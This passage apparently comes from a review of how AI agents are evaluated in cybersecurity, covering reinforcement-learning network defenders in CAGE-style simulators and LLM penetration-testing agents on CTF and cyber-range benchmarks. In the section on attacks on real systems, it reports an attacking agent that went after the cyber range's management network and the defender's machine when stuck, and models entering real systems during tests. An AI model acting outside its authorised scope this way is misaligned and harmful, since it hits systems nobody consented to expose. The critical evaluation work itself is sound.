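The expert defenders had an advantage partly because they had more information. They remembered which neighbours had gone quiet, while the standard PPO agent saw only the current step, with no record of this history. Hicks and colleagues point out that the PPO agent could not have learned the experts' strategy. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of who chose the actions with the effect of what each defender knew.

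The researchers then gave PPO a new set of observations, including its last action towards each neighbour and an estimate of which neighbours needed repair. Its average rose from −7,617.8 to −6,884.4, passing the best of the four simple rules. The designers deserve some of the credit, because their software calculated the repair estimates from the expert defenders' signals before the agent saw them.

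Better information closed only a small part of the gap. With the new observations, PPO prevented about 18% of the avoidable losses, while the expert rules prevented 85%. The PPO agents may also have been a weak example of DRL. Most of PPO's successes with several agents have relied on centralised training, which Hicks and colleagues didn't use. In centralised training, agents share information while they learn, even though they will later act separately.

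Hicks and colleagues got their best result from a mixed team, which lost about 90 fewer points than the experts alone. Seven of its 18 agents followed the expert rules, so the team's score alone is weak evidence of how much the 11 learned agents contributed. To test this, they also replaced the learned agents with idle ones. If the team did equally well with idle agents, the learned agents would deserve no credit for the result.

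### Competitions that learned defenders won

Simple rules don't always win. DRL defenders did well in the first two CAGE competitions, which had one defender instead of 18. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes an ensemble of PPO-trained policies that took second place in the second competition. A good placing shows that an agent beat most other entries, but not which part of the agent was responsible.

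The winner of the first competition used several specialised policies and a deep-learning supervisor that chose between them at every step. According to Hicks and colleagues, Foley's team later found that a bandit algorithm, a simpler method that tracks which choice has paid off best, made a more effective supervisor. The original supervisor evidently wasn't essential to the win, and the specialised policies may have deserved much of the credit.

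Tabular Q-learning can provide a similar test of the neural network. *Bridging Automated to Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Applebaum, Dennler and colleagues, 2022) analysed this older method, which learns from rewards but stores its estimate of each action's value in a table instead of a neural network. If the table does as well as a neural network with the same observations and rewards, the network has added nothing to the score.

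McFadden and colleagues excluded papers on tabular methods from their review, on the grounds that such methods fail in complex environments. A table can't generalise to situations the agent hasn't met, and it becomes unmanageably large as the number of possible situations grows. These limits are a good reason to expect DRL to outperform tabular methods on a large network, but on a small simulated network researchers can test whether it does.

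### When no existing method fits the task

McFadden and colleagues accept the argument that no fair baseline exists when a paper has substantially redefined its task. Their example is work by Goel and colleagues on protecting Active Directory, the system that manages accounts in many company networks. Existing approaches treat this task as static detection, but Goel and colleagues treat it as a game in which attacker and defender respond to each other. A detector makes no moves in such a game, so its score would mean little.

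When a paper redefines a task, McFadden and colleagues ask authors to explain why the change was needed and why deep reinforcement learning (DRL) suits the new version. Their example is malware generation. Many older attacks calculate small changes to the numerical features that a detector uses, but nobody has a reliable way to turn those changes back into a working program. A DRL agent can avoid the problem by modifying the program directly.

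This is a good argument for DRL over those particular attacks, but it doesn't show that DRL is better than other methods that modify files directly, such as random changes or genetic search, which repeatedly alters files and keeps the most promising versions. Anderson and colleagues report that earlier researchers used genetic search to evade two PDF detectors with a 100% success rate. However, that search had access to the detectors' numerical scores, while Anderson and colleagues' agents received only a verdict of malicious or harmless. A fair comparison would require the same files, permitted changes and feedback for both methods.

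Authors can use simple controls even when a task has no existing baseline. Any environment in which a DRL agent can choose actions also allows a random policy, and usually an agent that does nothing. Authors can write a few fixed rules for the new task and report the best of them. They can also remove information or actions from the trained agent and measure how far its score falls.

Random actions are a poor control for LLM agents, because random text typed into a command line almost never accomplishes anything. Two more informative controls are an ordinary scanner with the same time and access as the agent, and the agent's model in a plain harness. The harness alone can change a score a great deal, as it did for Kimi-K2.5 on CVE-Bench. A developer who compared a new model in an elaborate harness with an old model in a basic one could therefore easily mistake the harness's contribution for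 progress in the model.

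## Web and network targets that are easier than real ones

Researchers often test agents on websites and networks that are easier to attack than real ones. A test application may accept anything a visitor types, and a test network may have nobody watching for intruders. An agent may earn its score fairly on these targets and still do much worse against a working business, so the score overstates the agent's real-world ability.

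### What test targets leave out

Most tests remove much of the searching that a real attack requires. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that in a typical CTF challenge, the agent knows which machine to attack, that machine is certain to have a flaw, and no others distract the agent. In a company's network, most machines are useless to an intruder, who has to examine them to find that out. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), Liu, Dai and colleagues tried to reproduce this with eight simulated company networks. Of their 156 machines, 113 play no part in the intended attack, and the agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

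Tests also simplify the routes to the goal, which can raise or lower scores. Real networks often have several routes to the same machine, so an intruder who fails on one can try another. Each of the ten challenges that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used has a single solution path, which makes it harder than a real network in this respect. Machines built for teaching have the opposite problem, because their designers fill them with flaws. Happe and Cito describe an early test on such a machine in which language models always took the same easy routes. The researchers later put each type of flaw on a separate machine.

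Few tests include anyone who might notice the attack. Suppose an attack takes n steps in a row, each step works with probability p, and a defender notices and stops the intruder with probability d at each step. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds with probability:

[p × (1 − d)]ⁿ

An agent that must complete six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, finishes the attack 53% of the time on an undefended network. If a defender has a 10% chance of stopping it at each step, the figure drops to 28%. Adding a second, independent route to the undefended network would raise the figure from 53% to 78%. Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because they can retry a failed step. Retrying carries no risk in an undefended test, but on a defended network each retry gives the defender another chance to stop the agent.

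Some omissions make a test harder than a real attack. Happe and Cito note that employees on real networks use services insecurely during an attack, which can become part of the attack. Most simulated networks have no such employees. Liu and colleagues also left out phishing, which real intruders often use to get in.

### Web applications that filter their input

McFadden and colleagues used SQIRL, an agent that looks for SQL injection flaws, to measure the effect of leaving out input sanitisation. Many web applications sanitise what visitors type by removing or neutralising anything that could alter a database query. The benchmark had 20 training tasks and ten test tasks, five of which reproduce flaws from the CVE catalogue. The team trained one version of SQIRL on a mixture of sanitised and unsanitised targets, and another on the same flaws with the sanitisation removed. The table gives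 the share of flaws that each version found, averaged over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training targets | Found in unsanitised targets | Found in sanitised targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 88.5% (85.4 to 91.6) | 41.1% (33.9 to 48.4) |
| Unsanitised only | 88.7% (85.5 to 91.9) | 29.8% (22.9 to 36.8) |

The two versions differ by only 0.2 percentage points on the easy targets, but the version with mixed training leads by 11.3 points on the harder ones. A team that ran only the easy test would have no reason to prefer one version to the other.

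The two intervals for sanitised targets overlap slightly, between 33.9% and 36.8%, but this doesn't mean that the lead is due to chance. If the runs are independent, the margin of error for the difference comes from combining half the width of each interval:

√(7.25² + 6.95²) ≈ 10.0 points

The true lead could therefore plausibly be from about 1 to 21 points. Mixed training probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The intervals also describe only variation between runs, not between web applications, so a different set of ten test tasks might give a larger or smaller lead.

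How much the easy test overstates an agent's ability depends on the targets it will meet in practice. If a share s of them sanitise their input, the expected detection rate is:

s × (rate on sanitised targets) + (1 − s) × (rate on unsanitised targets)

If 90% of real targets sanitised their input, the agent with mixed training would find about 46% of the flaws and the other agent about 36%. The easy test's result of nearly 89% would overstate the first agent's performance by a factor of 1.9 and the second's by 2.5. This assumes that the benchmark's sanitisation is about as hard to get past as that of real applications. Neither that nor the actual share of real targets that sanitise their input is known.

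A modelling error seems to have lowered rather than raised the score of Link, the agent that looks for cross-site scripting flaws. McFadden and colleagues corrected the error by using 53 numbers instead of 47 to describe each situation, and the share of flaws found rose by 10.1 percentage points.

The calculation used for SQIRL gives this gain a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be between a loss of 8 points and a gain of 28. The revised agent's results also varied less from run to run, which is some evidence that the merged states had made training less reliable.

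If the gain is real, a reader who lowers a paper's score because of this error would be correcting it in the wrong direction.

### Single machines and whole networks

One of the main simplifications in tests of LLM agents is the size of the target. Most of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed used single machines, which can show whether an agent can exploit a flaw, but not whether it can use one compromised machine to reach the next. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), another review of automated penetration testing, concludes that CTF benchmarks can't support claims about an agent's ability to plan a complete attack. *CTFExplorer* (2026) moves a little closer to real conditions by giving an agent several web targets at once, so it has to decide where to spend its effort.

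CTF collections also test skills that penetration testers seldom use. Happe and Cito count only 19 web penetration testing tasks among the 200 in NYU CTF Bench. The others include forensics and reverse engineering, which companies often give to other specialists. Penetration testers spend more of their time looking for misconfigured systems and known flaws. CTF results still have some relevance to this work. Happe and Cito cite research showing that people apply what they learn in CTF exercises to professional assignments, but whether language models do the same is a separate question.

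*On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, compares six benchmarks with the stages of a real intrusion. It estimates what share of each benchmark's tasks involved each tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. In the table, "Initial compromise" covers the tactics an intruder uses to get in, and "Post-compromise" covers four that require a foothold: keeping access, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and collecting data.

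| Benchmark | Initial compromise | Post-compromise | Moving between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| Game of Active Directory | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% |

Missotten and colleagues compare these shares of tasks with an estimate that intruders spend about 80% of their time moving between machines. The estimate comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online, so it is weak evidence for such a precise comparison. The comparison also mixes shares of tasks with shares of time, and one difficult move between machines could take longer than ten easy scans.

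The grouping also understates what Game of Active Directory tests. Only 10% of the tasks in this simulated Windows network, which Happe and Cito used in earlier work, count as post-compromise, but another 80% involve finding passwords and exploring the network, which Missotten and colleagues put in neither group. The zeros for AI-Pentest-Benchmark and NYU CTF Bench are more reliable. Neither tests movement between machines, so a high score on either is no evidence that an agent can move between them.

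On larger networks, it is hard to measure how much an agent missed. Game of Active Directory, for example, has dozens of possible attack routes and no authoritative list of them, so an evaluator can count the machines and accounts an agent takes over but can't say what share of the network's weaknesses it found.

### The same model on easier and harder targets

Scores tend to fall when researchers move a model to more realistic targets. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench's CTF challenges in a single attempt. In the paper's own tests, the same model captured 14 of 27 flags (52%) on Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines, and 67 of 164 flags (41%) on eight simulated networks from MHBench.

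The harness, time limits and kinds of task changed along with the targets, so realism can't explain the whole fall from 93% to 41%. The results within MHBench are easier to compare because every session lasted 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 captured every flag on the four small and medium networks, so an evaluator who used only those would have reported a perfect score. It captured 20 of 30 flags on a network of 30 machines and 8 of 25 on another large network.

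Liu and colleagues varied how much they told the agent about the same targets. Their web test contains 110 flaws in 15 real applications. Given only each application's address, GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt. With hints about the flaws, the average rose to 33.0%. On the simulated company networks, hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

Finding the vulnerable page was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. A test that takes the agent straight to the vulnerable page removes this difficulty.

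The 16.1% figure can also make the agent look weaker than it is. It is the share of flaws found, and the average application has about seven. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. An intruder may need only one, although some kinds of flaw don't provide a way in. On CVE-Bench, where an agent passes by causing any one of eight kinds of damage, OpenAI's models have scored around 90%. Part of the gap between 90% and 16% exists because the two tests count different things.

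Ordinary system protections can have as large an effect as input filters. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a guide to security benchmarks, describes ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn known flaws in real programs into working attacks. Claude Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws. When the evaluators switched on standard protections, such as randomizing the location of code and data in memory, it succeeded on 45, a relative fall of 71%. Most software in use has at least some of these protections, so the lower figure is the better guide to what the model could do to an ordinary computer.

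But a low score on a realistic target may reflect a weak harness rather than the model's limits. The same guide reports that Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical data in only 3 of 40 MHBench networks with the best earlier harness, but in 37 of the same networks with Incalmo. Incalmo let the model plan in broad steps and left the detailed commands to specialised agents.

An evaluation can also understate ability because of the models it tests. The best model that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested completed an average of 35% of the checkpoints in their challenges, but to control costs they had excluded any model that charged more than $10 per million tokens of output. Although their result is a fair measure of the cheaper models, it is a poor guide to how well the models available to a well-funded attacker would perform.

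### Cyber ranges with active defenders

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising attack and defence. Many ranges are static, with no active defender and no changes except those the attacker makes. This has begun to improve. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a shift from isolated CTF challenges in 2023 and 2024 to tests that include defences in 2025 and 2026.

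The newer tests use different kinds of defences. *PACEbench* (2025) calls for web filters, intrusion detection and honeypots, which are decoys that attract intruders and expose them. These can obstruct or reveal an attack, but they don't plan a response. *ZERO-APT* (2026) adds a language model that reads the system's logs and responds to what it finds. This defender has three levels of strength. At the lowest, it has no detection rules and has to pick out the attack from logs full of normal activity. The middle level gives it four detection rules and clean logs, and the highest adds information about the attacker's methods. Few real companies have clean logs. Because the rules and the clean logs are introduced together, comparing the first two levels can't separate their effects.

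Some of Liu and colleagues' networks include antivirus software, honeypots or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Agents could often recover when the antivirus software removed one of their files. They also kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them on a real network. The score is the number of machines an agent has compromised, so these alarms don't lower it unless the defender acts on them.

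Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of a defender most directly. They ran the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on two MHBench networks with and without an AI defender. The table shows the flags the attacker captured in an hour.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
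| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one of the 30 machines made almost no difference because the attacker used the others, but defending all 30 stopped it completely. The attacker's score without a defender is therefore a very poor guide to how it would do if the same network were well defended.

However, the results overstate the defenders' success. On the larger network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. This kept intruders out, but it also locked out customers and staff, and the test deducted no points for that. MiniCAGE at least deducts a point each time its defender restores a machine.

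The researchers also credited defenders with protecting flags that the attacker hadn't captured even when unopposed. With a defender on one database machine, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, as many as with no defence, yet the paper's table gives that defender a success rate of 33%. Another defender gets 30%, although the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defence. The paper's introduction contains a similar mistake, giving the fall in the capture rate as "100% to 0%" on both networks when the rate on the larger one fell from 67%.

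Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then tested the attacker on two private training networks from the company CYBER RANGES, giving the defender a 30-minute head start. On the first network, without a defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours in one session and only six in another, during which some workstations crashed. With a defender, it took over six in about 12 hours. The researchers describe the drop from 11 to six as a 45% reduction, but that comparison leaves out the other undefended session. The longer time with a defender is better evidence that the defender made a difference.

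On the second network, the attacker eventually controlled 16 machines when there was no defender, but this took about 48 hours over several sessions. Against a defender it controlled none, but the researchers ended that session after just under seven hours. The first undefended session is a fairer comparison, because it lasted about four hours, and in it the attacker took control of three machines. The defender detected and blocked the intruder within 48 minutes, so it probably helped, but its effect over a few hours was closer to three machines than to 16.

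A smaller defending model also lost no machines on this network, even though it set its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the network's firewalls. The researchers attribute the result mainly to protections that were already in place. A defender can therefore get a perfect score without doing much, just as an attacker can look capable because its target was weak. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, companies that sell the tools they tested, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

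### Attacks on real systems

Agents have also succeeded against software that wasn't built for testing. During Liu and colleagues' web test, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw could let an attacker write files outside the intended folder and possibly take control of the service. The agent received no credit for this because the flaw wasn't on the benchmark's list. ComfyUI is real software, but the agent attacked the researchers' own local copy rather than a service in real use.

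Other agents have worked on live systems. Missotten and colleagues report that XBOW, a commercial penetration-testing agent, reached first place on the global leaderboard of HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of about 8,000 machines in which an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants. It is hard to attribute either result to unusually easy targets, but neither is a success rate. XBOW's ranking doesn't show how many sites the agent examined without finding anything, and an automated system can examine far more sites than a person can.

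Agents sometimes attack systems that nobody meant to include in the test. In a study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, when the attacking agent got stuck, it went after the infrastructure that ran the cyber range, including the management network and the defender's machine. The researchers had to add explicit limits to its instructions. In 2026 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and others reported that models had entered or attacked real systems during tests. Nobody had designed those systems to be vulnerable, so these incidents are strong evidence that agents can also succeed outside artificial environments.

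The incidents can't be used to estimate how often an agent would succeed, because that would require a count of all the real systems the models tried to enter, including those they failed to enter. The systems they entered may also have been less secure than average, since weak systems are the easiest to break into.

A low success rate is enough for some attackers. An agent that gets into 1% of the websites it tries would be nearly useless against one chosen company, but a criminal who tried 10,000 sites could expect to get into about 100. A score from easy targets would overstate the danger to the chosen company, while a low score on realistic targets could hide the danger from a criminal who attacks many sites.

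## Cyber defence simulators with fixed opponents and fixed rules

In most simulators of network defence, the attacker follows a script, the network never changes, and the rules fix when each side moves. An agent that trains under these conditions can learn the script and the rules as well as general defensive skills. If the test uses the same conditions, the agent's score will overstate how well it would do against an intruder who behaved differently.

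### The CAGE challenges and MiniCAGE

Many researchers use the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021 and runs on the CybORG simulator. CAGE 4 has several defenders on a company network. MiniCAGE, a simplified copy of CAGE 2, runs up to about 1,000 times as fast as the original when many games run in parallel.

The simulated network has 13 machines in three subnets. The first contains five users' machines, the second contains three company servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains four operational machines, including the critical server. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line takes the quickest route to the critical server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every user's machine or ordinary operational machine the attacker controls, and 1 point for every company server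 or the critical server.

Emerson and colleagues checked the copy by running three scripted defenders against both attackers in the old and new simulators, with 500 games for each pairing. The average scores matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two simulators behave alike with simple defenders, although a trained agent may reach situations that these scripts seldom produce.

The score is a sum of penalties, so it can't be read as a success rate. A defender could score −20 by letting the attacker disrupt the critical server twice (10 points each time), restoring 20 machines (1 point each), or leaving two user machines under the attacker's control for 100 steps. The owner of a real network would consider these very different results.

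CAGE 2 scores are easier to interpret when compared with the score of a defender that does nothing. Wolk and colleagues report that such a defender loses about 1,134 points to B-line and 972 to Meander over 100 steps. A defender that scores −20 against B-line therefore prevents 98% of that loss, and one that scores −40 prevents 96%.

### Reversing the order of moves

In each step of MiniCAGE, the attacker and the defender each make one move. McFadden and colleagues trained each defender under one of three move orders (attacker first, defender first, or random), then tested each kind of defender under all three. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

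| Order in training | Test: attacker first | Test: defender first | Test: random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 (−16.7 to −14.8) | −21.0 (−23.1 to −19.0) | −18.3 (−19.6 to −17.0) |
| Defender first | −72.7 (−79.9 to −65.6) | −17.2 (−17.7 to −16.7) | −45.5 (−49.0 to −42.0) |
| Random | −28.4 (−31.2 to −25.6) | −19.9 (−20.6 to −19.2) | −24.6 (−26.2 to −22.9) |

Reversing the order quadrupled the losses of the defender that had trained by moving first, but raised the losses of the one that had trained by moving second by only a third. A likely reason, which McFadden and colleagues didn't test, is the age of the defender's information. The moves alternate in either order, but the defender receives its observation at the end of each step, so it sees the attacker's latest move before acting only if it moves first. A defender used to up-to-date information may fail when that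 information is one move old, while one used to older information loses little when it gets newer information.

Training with the attacker moving first was a better remedy than training with a random order. Even in the random-order test, the defender trained that way scored −18.3, against −24.6 for the randomly trained one. The two scored about the same when the defender moved first.

It is unclear which specialist resembles the defenders in earlier research. McFadden and colleagues describe defender-first as the original order in the body of their paper, but in the appendix they write "Red first, then Blue" (red is the attacker). Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, who all worked on McFadden's paper too, also call attacker-first the standard order in CAGE 2 in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026). If attacker-first is standard, agents trained in the standard simulator probably have the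 more robust policy, and the fall from −17.2 to −72.7 applies to a variant that few others have used. If defender-first is standard, many published defenders may share the weakness. McFadden and colleagues have released their code, which should show the order used in their own experiments.

Irregular timing can also make defence harder, even for an agent trained with it. Bates and colleagues used Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, to train and test defenders on networks of 2 to 50 machines. With one conventional reward function, the attacker held an average of 5.7 machines when it moved first, 4.0 when the defender moved first, and 13.2 when the order varied. Each defender was trained under the same turn-order rule it faced in the test, so unfamiliarity can't explain the increase. The varied order sometimes gave the attacker two moves in a row, as a real intruder might get.

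Real attackers and defenders don't take turns. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice of a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It recommends avoiding turns unless the real problem has a natural order, and testing how sensitive an agent is to the order if the simulator keeps turns. It also recommends giving actions different durations, since scanning a machine and restoring it don't take equally long.

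### Changing the attacker

McFadden and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the two scripted attackers, keeping the defender-first order throughout.

| Attacker in training | Test: B-line | Test: Meander | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
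| Both | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. Testing it only against B-line would have produced a score of −19.0 and hidden this weakness. Even against Meander, it did far better than a defender that does nothing, which loses about 972 points in CAGE 2.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that a defender trained against both attackers outperforms the specialists on the mixed test and against the attacker missing from each specialist's training. The results support the second part of this claim. Against Meander, the mixed defender beat the B-line specialist by 25 points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 43 if the runs are independent. Against B-line, it beat the Meander specialist by 39 points, with a range of about 19 to 58.

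On the mixed test, however, the difference between −60.2 and −61.4 is within the margin of error, and so is the larger gap to the Meander specialist's −70.2. Mixed training reduced the damage from an unfamiliar attacker, but the mixed defender lost twice as many points to B-line as the B-line specialist did.

The value of this insurance depends on how often each attacker appears. Every mixed score in the table is close to the average of the two separate scores, as it would be if each attacker appeared half the time. If Meander appears in a share m of games, the expected losses are:

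B-line specialist: 19.0 + 85.1m

Mixed defender: 40.2 + 39.0m

The two defenders' combined scores are equal when m is about 0.46. A test with slightly fewer Meander games would have favoured the specialist, and one with many more would have clearly favoured the mixed defender. Nobody knows the right proportion for real intruders, so the separate scores are more useful than the combined one.

Better training might also remove much of the trade-off. Wolk and colleagues tuned the training settings and trained a single defender on an equal mixture of the two attackers in the original CAGE 2. Over 100 steps, it scored −17.0 against B-line and −22.8 against Meander, much better than McFadden's mixed defender. The simulators differ in some details, such as the choice of decoys, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that mixed training can achieve better results than the table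 shows.

Even a defender trained against both scripts can do worse when one of them changes. Wolk and colleagues altered Meander so that it could attack machines it already controlled. This wasted some of its moves, and a defender that did nothing lost only 794 points to it instead of 972. Five of their six trained defenders nevertheless did worse than before. The ensemble that had come second in the competition fell from −19.5 to −26.8. The drop is small, but the new attacker was weaker, so the defenders must have relied partly on how the original Meander behaved. The sixth defender, which had been the worst against the original, improved from −57.9 to −42.1.

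A more aggressive attacker has a much larger effect on CAGE 4 scores. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, tested the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a new attacker called Wrecker. Wrecker has the same actions as the standard attacker but different odds of choosing them. It spends less time exploring and more time disrupting services, and it keeps returning to machines it already controls. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

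This sixfold increase is partly due to a more destructive attacker, which would increase any defender's losses. But much of the loss was avoidable in principle. Based on Rice and colleagues' published percentages, a rule-based defender that could see every compromised machine would have scored about −275 against Wrecker. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss a defender with ordinary alerts could have avoided.

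None of these attackers learns from the defender the way a human intruder would. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend attackers that switch strategies or learn alongside the defender. They also question the fixed length of games, which in MiniCAGE end after 100 steps and start again with a fresh network. Some intruders stay hidden for months before they act, and a defender can't learn from harm that would occur after the game ends. Real networks also change over time as software is updated and new machines are added.

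### One network, known in advance

B-line starts with knowledge of the network's layout, which makes it efficient but also predictable. Wolk and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained a defender that could see every intrusion without false alarms and always knew which attacker it faced. Its combined CAGE 2 score, the sum of its averages for games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, was −54.7. Their best ensemble, which had the usual noisy observations, scored −57.1 and did better than the fully informed defender against B-line. The fully informed defender had mostly default training settings, so perfect information might have helped a better-tuned agent more. Still, a defender that has learned an attacker's routine can partly compensate for noisy observations, and it would lose that advantage against an intruder with no routine.

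The defender can also memorise the network. Its observation is a list of numbers, and each position always refers to the same machine, so the policy can learn facts about a particular machine instead of general signs of an attack. Wolk and colleagues tested their six defenders, without retraining, on three altered networks. Swapping the names and operating systems of four users' machines, and the order in which the attacker discovered them, lowered the best ensemble's combined score from −57.1 to −166.2. Swapping two company servers lowered it to −172.3. Two simple scripted defenders scored within a few percent of their original results, because they hadn't learned anything specific to the old layout.

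These swaps are harsher than most real mismatches, since a company usually knows which operating system each machine runs. The third network had the same machines but gave the attacker extra routes between them, which Wolk and colleagues consider more realistic. The ensemble scored −71.2 on it, a loss about a quarter larger than before. All these scores are still much better than the −823.9 of a simple rule that restores machines after an alert, so the learned defenders kept most of their advantage.

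Hicks and colleagues warn about "magic" observations, the workshop participants' term for observations that no real monitoring tool could supply. A simulator tracks which machines the attacker controls and can easily pass this information to the defender, whereas a company has only logs and alerts. They recommend building observations from the output of real detection tools, as the Cyberwheel simulator does. They also suggest describing each machine separately, in a form that still works when the network grows, so that an agent needn't memorise positions in a list.

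### Rewards that miss part of the attack

The order of moves also affects what the score counts. Suppose an attacker takes over a third machine and the defender cleans it before the step ends. A simulator that calculates penalties only at the end of the step will record two compromised machines, although the attacker briefly held three. Bates and colleagues therefore propose a "ground truth" score:

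score at step t = max(compromised machines during the step, compromised machines at its end)

In this example the score is max(3, 2) = 3, and a lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on the reward used in training, so it also allows a fair comparison between agents trained with different rewards.

They used it to compare the standard CAGE 2 penalties with simpler rewards in MiniCAGE. One simple reward gave the defender a point for each step in which the attacker compromised no machine beyond its starting position among the users' machines. Over 25 training runs, agents trained on this reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines per step (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.34), compared with 1.41 (1.31 to 1.51) for agents trained on the standard penalties.

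Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards can produce more effective and less risky defenders. Their results from Yawning Titan strongly support this, but those from MiniCAGE are mixed. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple-reward agents had 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard agents. The attacker also disrupted the critical server more often against the simple-reward agents (0.28 times per game, compared with 0.03), but it gained full control of company servers far less often (1.31 times per game, compared with 21.80).

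Which agent is better depends on what the owner wants to protect. The ground truth score corrects one flaw in the official score, but it weights a user's laptop and the critical server equally, while the official score gives more weight to the machines that matter more. Hicks and colleagues recommend reporting which machines the attacker reached, how often, and what the defender did about it, because a single total doesn't show these differences.

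Both the official score and the ground truth score use the simulator's record of which machines are compromised. This is sensible for a test, but no real network can supply that information, so a company could not calculate the same score for a deployed agent or use the same reward to keep training it.

### Errors and undocumented rules

Emerson and colleagues found several faults in the original CAGE 2 simulator. Some exploits failed on machines where they should have worked, and only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. Both faults could make a defender look better than it was. Other faults could make the defender's job harder. For example, the simulator treated one type of decoy as another, and on some machines it often failed to show the defender that an attack had happened. Emerson and colleagues repaired these faults but didn't report how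 much each had changed published scores, so the net effect is unknown.

In CAGE 4, an undocumented penalty affects the comparison between leading defenders. Actions take several steps, and a restoration takes five. If a defender orders a new action while an earlier one is still running, the simulator discards the order without an error message. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator still deducts a point if the discarded order was a restoration. The challenge's published reward tables list no penalty for restorations, and its standard observations don't show that an agent is busy.

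KEEP and H-MARL both include code that checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL, the score fell by 146 points, from about −136 to −282, even though the simulator carried out exactly the same actions and the network was equally well defended. A new agent without such a check could therefore score much worse than H-MARL while defending just as well, and a researcher who used it as a baseline would overstate another agent's advantage.

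The penalty for restoring a machine matters even when every order goes through. It makes up 41% of KEEP's losses and accounts for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. A penalty is reasonable, because restoring a machine interrupts its users, but most of the gap therefore reflects how often each defender restored machines rather than how well it kept intruders out.

### Language models as defenders

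Researchers have begun to test language models on the same simulators. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) introduced teams of LLM agents and DRL agents to CAGE 4. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model to guide a DRL defender during training. Its tests cover the first two CAGE challenges, each with 13 machines and the same two attackers, B-line and Meander. Adding a language model doesn't broaden these tests, so a good result would still be weak evidence that the defender can handle unfamiliar attackers.

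Turn-based simulators also do not count the time a defender takes to decide. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) reports that one security-focused language model needed about 3.7 seconds per response on a powerful server, while a DRL policy needed milliseconds. In CAGE 2, both take one turn. The delay may not matter if a defender acts once every half-minute, but it could be harmful against an automated attack that moves within seconds. Language models may also have knowledge of real attacks that a DRL agent has to learn from scratch, which could help them against attackers that behave differently from the scripted ones. Testing this would require attackers that neither kind of defender has encountered.

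### From the simulator to a realistic network

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained two DRL defenders in a simulator, then tested transfer by running them on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. Every 30 seconds, the defender checked for new alerts and could shut down a machine or cut its connections to other subnets. Each defender was penalised for machines that the attacker controlled and for those it had taken out of service itself.

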